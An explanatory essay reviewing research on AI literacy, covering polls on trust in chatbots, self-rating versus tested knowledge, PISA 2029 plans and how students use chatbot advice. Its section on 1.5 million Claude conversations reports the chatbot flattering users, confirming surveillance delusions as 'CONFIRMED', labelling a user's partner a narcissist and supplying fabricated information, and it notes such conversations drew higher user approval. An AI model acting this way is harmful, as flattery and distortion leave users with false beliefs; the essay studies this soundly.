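People can also distrust chatbots without knowing how they fail. In a 2024 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by Fortune (2024), about two-thirds of American adults were not very or not at all confident that AI tools provide reliable and factual information. If many of them thought of a chatbot as a faulty database, they would have no reason to trust it more on a heavily documented subject, such as the Second World War, than on a minor poet.

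Polls about whether people check AI answers are harder to interpret. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a press release from the company Clear Spark Digital about a survey of 2,127 American adults, reports that 78.5% have made a real-life decision based on information from AI, but only 17% consistently check the answers. The 17% figure is not necessarily alarming, because checking every answer would waste time. Someone who looks up every medicine dose but no film recommendations would have to answer "sometimes", and so would someone who checks at random.

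None of these questions was about flattery or agents that work around an instruction, so the polls can't show how many people know of either. The polls also covered only adults.

In the physics study *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), 19 high-school pupils working in groups used ChatGPT during a practical lesson. All but one of the groups said that relying on it for calculations might be a bad idea. Most groups also said that its answers on theory seemed reliable and that they felt no need to check them. One group that had used an equation from ChatGPT said they could not know whether it was correct, because it came without a source.

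These pupils knew roughly where the chatbot was weak, which is more useful than a general warning. But this knowledge goes out of date. Models have become much better at mathematics since 2024, so a pupil who still distrusts the arithmetic and trusts the theory may now be checking the wrong part of the answer. If asked in a poll whether chatbots make mistakes, nearly all of these pupils would probably have correctly said yes.

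### Rating oneself and taking a test

Researchers can measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves or by setting questions that have right answers. *Landscape of AI Literacy Assessments*, a 2026 review of 23 published measures, found that most rely on self-ratings, which are easy to write and which people at any skill level can answer.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both kinds of measure to 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. For the self-rating, teachers said how far they agreed with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." For the test, they answered multiple-choice questions about classroom situations. One asked which of four tasks suited a chatbot set to a high temperature, which makes its wording less predictable. (The right answer was brainstorming new designs for a game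 character.)

Teachers' self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores. Correlations between parts of the two measures ran from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. Imprecise measures can hide a stronger relationship, but correcting for this, with both reliabilities near 0.75, would raise the highest correlation to only about 0.32. Teachers' ratings of their own ability to evaluate AI correlated at 0.10 with the part of the test on evaluating what AI can do.

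Zhang and colleagues then sorted the teachers into six groups by their pattern of scores. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but did worse on the test. Another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored close to the average. Teachers therefore underestimated themselves at least as often as they overestimated themselves.

These labels have limited meaning. Agreement on a five-point scale and correct answers on a test have no common unit, so the researchers compared each teacher with the average teacher on both measures. If every teacher had overrated themselves by the same amount, this method would not have revealed it.

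### Does learning about AI make people overconfident?

One result from Taiwan suggests that AI literacy teaching might lead teachers to overestimate themselves. Zhang and colleagues separately analysed teachers with and without previous AI literacy learning, and only those with previous learning included a group that overestimated itself. This group contained 75 of the 186 teachers, and the overestimation was mild. A little teaching may have given them the vocabulary to feel competent.

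I would not build much on this comparison, a careful reader might say, and the paper gives several reasons for caution.

Teachers who chose to study AI may have been confident to begin with. The discussion section also contradicts the results, because it describes overestimation among teachers without previous learning and the analysis found none in that group. The counts are inconsistent too. The percentages for all 358 people who completed the survey imply that about 144 had previous learning, but the analysis of 288 of them includes 186 with previous learning.

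Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*, found a similar pattern when comparing students by their experience with generative AI. They surveyed 212 engineering students at the University of Louisville, Kentucky, in their first week of classes in 2025. Students with more experience rated themselves higher than the others (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but answered fewer test questions correctly (55% against 60%). Across all students, test scores and self-ratings were essentially unrelated (*r* = .07).

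The gap in knowledge is about half a question on an 11-question test. The test was also rather unreliable (α = .53, where researchers usually want at least .7), so a second sitting might have ranked the students quite differently. The study suggests that using AI a lot can raise people's confidence without raising their knowledge. It doesn't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, because the experienced students had used AI more but hadn't studied it more.

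### Which measure predicts behaviour?

A test is more useful if it predicts how well people work with a chatbot. Das and colleagues took their 11 questions from the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT), whose developers checked whether it does. The Debrief's *AI Literacy* reports that GLAT scores predicted how well students did on a visual analysis task with a chatbot's help, but students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skills did not. Similarly, Clerc and colleagues found in the French workshop study that self-ratings did not reliably predict behaviour.

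Doing well with a chatbot's help is different from noticing when it is wrong. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether students noticed a chatbot's errors. Fifty computing students worked on 14 programming problems, each with a recommendation from a chatbot, and the researchers had put errors into six of the recommendations. Students' ratings of their own AI literacy were not significantly related to how often they accepted wrong recommendations or rejected right ones.

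By contrast, students who rated their own programming knowledge higher rejected fewer of the right recommendations (*r* = −.44) and made better decisions overall (*r* = .37). Programming self-ratings may have been more predictive because programmers soon find out whether their code runs, whereas nobody marks their judgements of a chatbot. With only 50 students, though, the study would have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.28, so AI literacy may have had a small effect.

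Some questionnaires make careful users look worse. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 American undergraduates and identified a "strategic" group, about a third of them, who used AI deliberately and evaluated its output. This group scored lowest on the standard measures of outcomes. Hossain attributes this to the wording, which typically asks students whether they use AI tools to achieve some result, so a student who achieves it without AI has to disagree.

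About 13% of the students declined to use AI for ethical reasons, and such questionnaires can't score them well either. This makes the questionnaires a poor fit for schools that follow the OECD and European Commission, which treat an informed decision not to use AI as part of AI literacy. But Hossain's evidence also consists of self-reports, so it can't establish that the strategic students caught more errors.

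### What PISA will measure in 2029

The OECD's PISA study tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and in 2029 it will add Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy. Pupils will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. This is a clear improvement on a questionnaire because the software can present every pupil with the same faults and record how they respond.

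Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the assessment framework in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*. Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz make the case for the test in a separate article, *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age*, which begins with internet users who regularly encounter false or manipulated information. The expert group includes Renee Hobbs, a specialist in media literacy, and Jon Roozenbeek, who studies misinformation.

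The test is therefore more certain to cover false content than any other failure. It may or may not include tasks involving flattery, a system that pursues the wrong goal, or an agent that misreports its work. The OECD and European Commission's framework for schools, which will inform the study, gives little indication because it does not cover the last two.

A simulated chatbot would be a good way to test how pupils respond to flattery. It could praise a weak argument the pupil had just written, and the software could record whether the pupil revised the argument, asked for criticism or submitted it unchanged. Tasks on false content should also include correct answers, so that pupils can't get the top score by rejecting everything.

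The simulation will also become dated, because its designers have to set the chatbot's behaviour well before 2029 to make results comparable between countries. If they give it the obvious errors that chatbots made in 2024, they will measure how well pupils handle a kind of chatbot that few of them still use.

### What students do with a chatbot's advice

*Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) examines how younger pupils use a chatbot for science. Oudeyer (2025), a co-author, describes the study in a presentation. In 2024, 72 pupils aged 13 to 15 from four schools in south-western France did six homework-style exercises with ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. They judged suggested prompts, some of which lacked necessary context, and could use them or write their own.

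The pupils' success rate was 51%, about the same as for pupils without the workshop in the later French experiment, which had a very similar design. Pupils using a chatbot that can answer questions about school science evidently don't always give good answers themselves. The score alone can't show what went wrong, because a pupil might have asked a poor question, accepted a poor answer or misunderstood a good one.

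*Do Students Rely on AI?* separates these possibilities. In autumn 2023, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had students work on a quiz for half an hour with GPT-4 instead of their usual study partners. They collected 315 conversations from 182 students and classified each one by whether the advice was right and relevant, whether the student followed it and whether the final answer was correct. The table leaves out 47 conversations in which the advice was right but didn't address the question.

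| What the student did | Right and relevant advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it and answered correctly | 65 | 17 |
| Followed it and answered wrongly | 66 | 13 |
| Ignored it and answered correctly | 35 | 9 |
| Ignored it and answered wrongly | 46 | 17 |
| Total | 212 | 56 |

Students failed after ignoring good AI advice in 22% of the cases where the advice was good, and after following bad advice in 23% of the cases where it was bad. The researchers conclude that students did not over-rely on AI, because the first kind of failure (46) far outnumbered the second (13). But good advice was nearly four times as common as bad advice, so students had many more chances to ignore it.

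The table also shows little sign that students could tell good advice from bad. They followed 62% of the good advice and 54% of the bad, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As models improve, fewer students will follow bad advice even if their judgement stays the same.

The figures for bad advice are especially uncertain. Students who followed bad advice were right slightly more often (17 out of 30) than students who followed good advice (65 out of 131), which is hard to believe. Mislabelling may explain this. GPT-4o assigned most of the labels and agreed with human experts in just over 85% of the cases compared. If it misjudged 10% of the advice in either direction, about half of the 56 answers marked wrong would actually have been right.

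In the largest group in the table, with 66 conversations, students followed good advice and still got the answer wrong. In one example, the chatbot correctly told a student to divide heat by temperature. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, presumably because they had left the temperature in Celsius. To avoid this mistake, the student needed a better grasp of physics, not a lesson on AI. Similarly, Pitts and colleagues found that programming knowledge helped their students more than self-rated AI literacy did.

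How students ask AI for help may also affect what they learn. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of board-game puzzles. People who explained their thinking to an AI assistant tended to play better afterwards without it, and people who asked it for the solution tended to play worse. This may be because stronger players had more thoughts to explain. The assistant was also given the best moves, so the result is about learning from good advice, not spotting bad advice.

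### Flattery in 1.5 million conversations

People who ask for personal advice often have reason to seek praise, while students working on a quiz have little, but researchers rarely see those advice conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and the researchers did not read the users' messages themselves. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

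One study of Claude conversations examined "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation might leave people with false beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or have them act in ways that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe form was reality distortion, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

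Rates differ widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Someone who mainly asks a chatbot about friends and family therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rate.

Flattery was the most common way conversations risked distorting reality, followed by unjustified precision about things nobody could know. Invented facts were less common. In some of the worst cases, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". The distortions most often concerned what another person thought or felt, which people can't settle by checking three reliable sources. For example, Claude declared that someone's partner was a narcissist.

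The method probably exaggerates the difference between flattery and invention, because a model reading a transcript can detect that the chatbot agreed with everything but may miss that a plausible reference doesn't exist. Rare events are also hard to count. At the reported rate, about 1,140 conversations in the sample involved severe reality distortion, but wrongly flagging just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would account for about 750 of them. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so "moderate" cases could still have been rated "severe".

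They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. These signs were rare. In 0.048% of conversations, there was evidence that a user had taken on a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had acted against their own values. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

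In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the cause could be a change in the models or in who gives feedback. The higher approval is more worrying than the increase, because developers may use such ratings to train models.

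### Why the results seem to conflict

Polls show widespread distrust of chatbots, while Sharma and colleagues found people who let a chatbot judge their relationships. Both can be true because pollsters ask about AI in general and include people who never use it, whereas records of use cover only people who chose to start a conversation. The same person can also tell a pollster that AI is unreliable and later believe what a chatbot says about a particular quarrel.

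The Johns Hopkins students ignored a lot of good advice, while some of Claude's users accepted far too much. Differences in subject and circumstances probably explain most of the contrast. In 2023, an unfamiliar program had replaced the students' human study partner, and each quiz question had a right answer. Claude's users in 2025 had chosen the chatbot themselves, and often already hoped for a particular answer to their questions.

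The different methods agree on two points. First, using AI is not a reliable way to learn how it works. In the Searchlight poll, frequent users were more likely to know how AI learns to write, but users did no better on what a chatbot does when it replies or what "hallucination" means. Experienced students in Louisville did slightly worse on the test. Second, satisfaction is a poor sign that a chatbot has served someone well. Pitts and colleagues found that students who accepted more wrong recommendations were more satisfied with the chatbot and trusted it more. Similarly, Claude's users gave more approval to riskier conversations.

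Hardly any of this evidence connects a belief or habit to a particular course. Mishra compared respondents by age, education, occupation and use of AI, but not by what they had been taught. Zhang and colleagues asked teachers whether they had studied AI literacy before, which counts a lunchtime talk the same as a university module. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues had only single conversations, and could not know whether a user had ever heard of sycophancy.

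Researchers could get better evidence in England, where schools began compulsory lessons on the risks of chatbots in September 2026. If some schools taught the topic in autumn and others in spring, researchers could ask both groups of pupils the same questions at Christmas and have them use the same flattering chatbot. PISA could make a rougher comparison in 2029 by asking pupils which AI lessons they had taken. Many 15-year-olds won't remember, so it would be wise to ask their schools as well.
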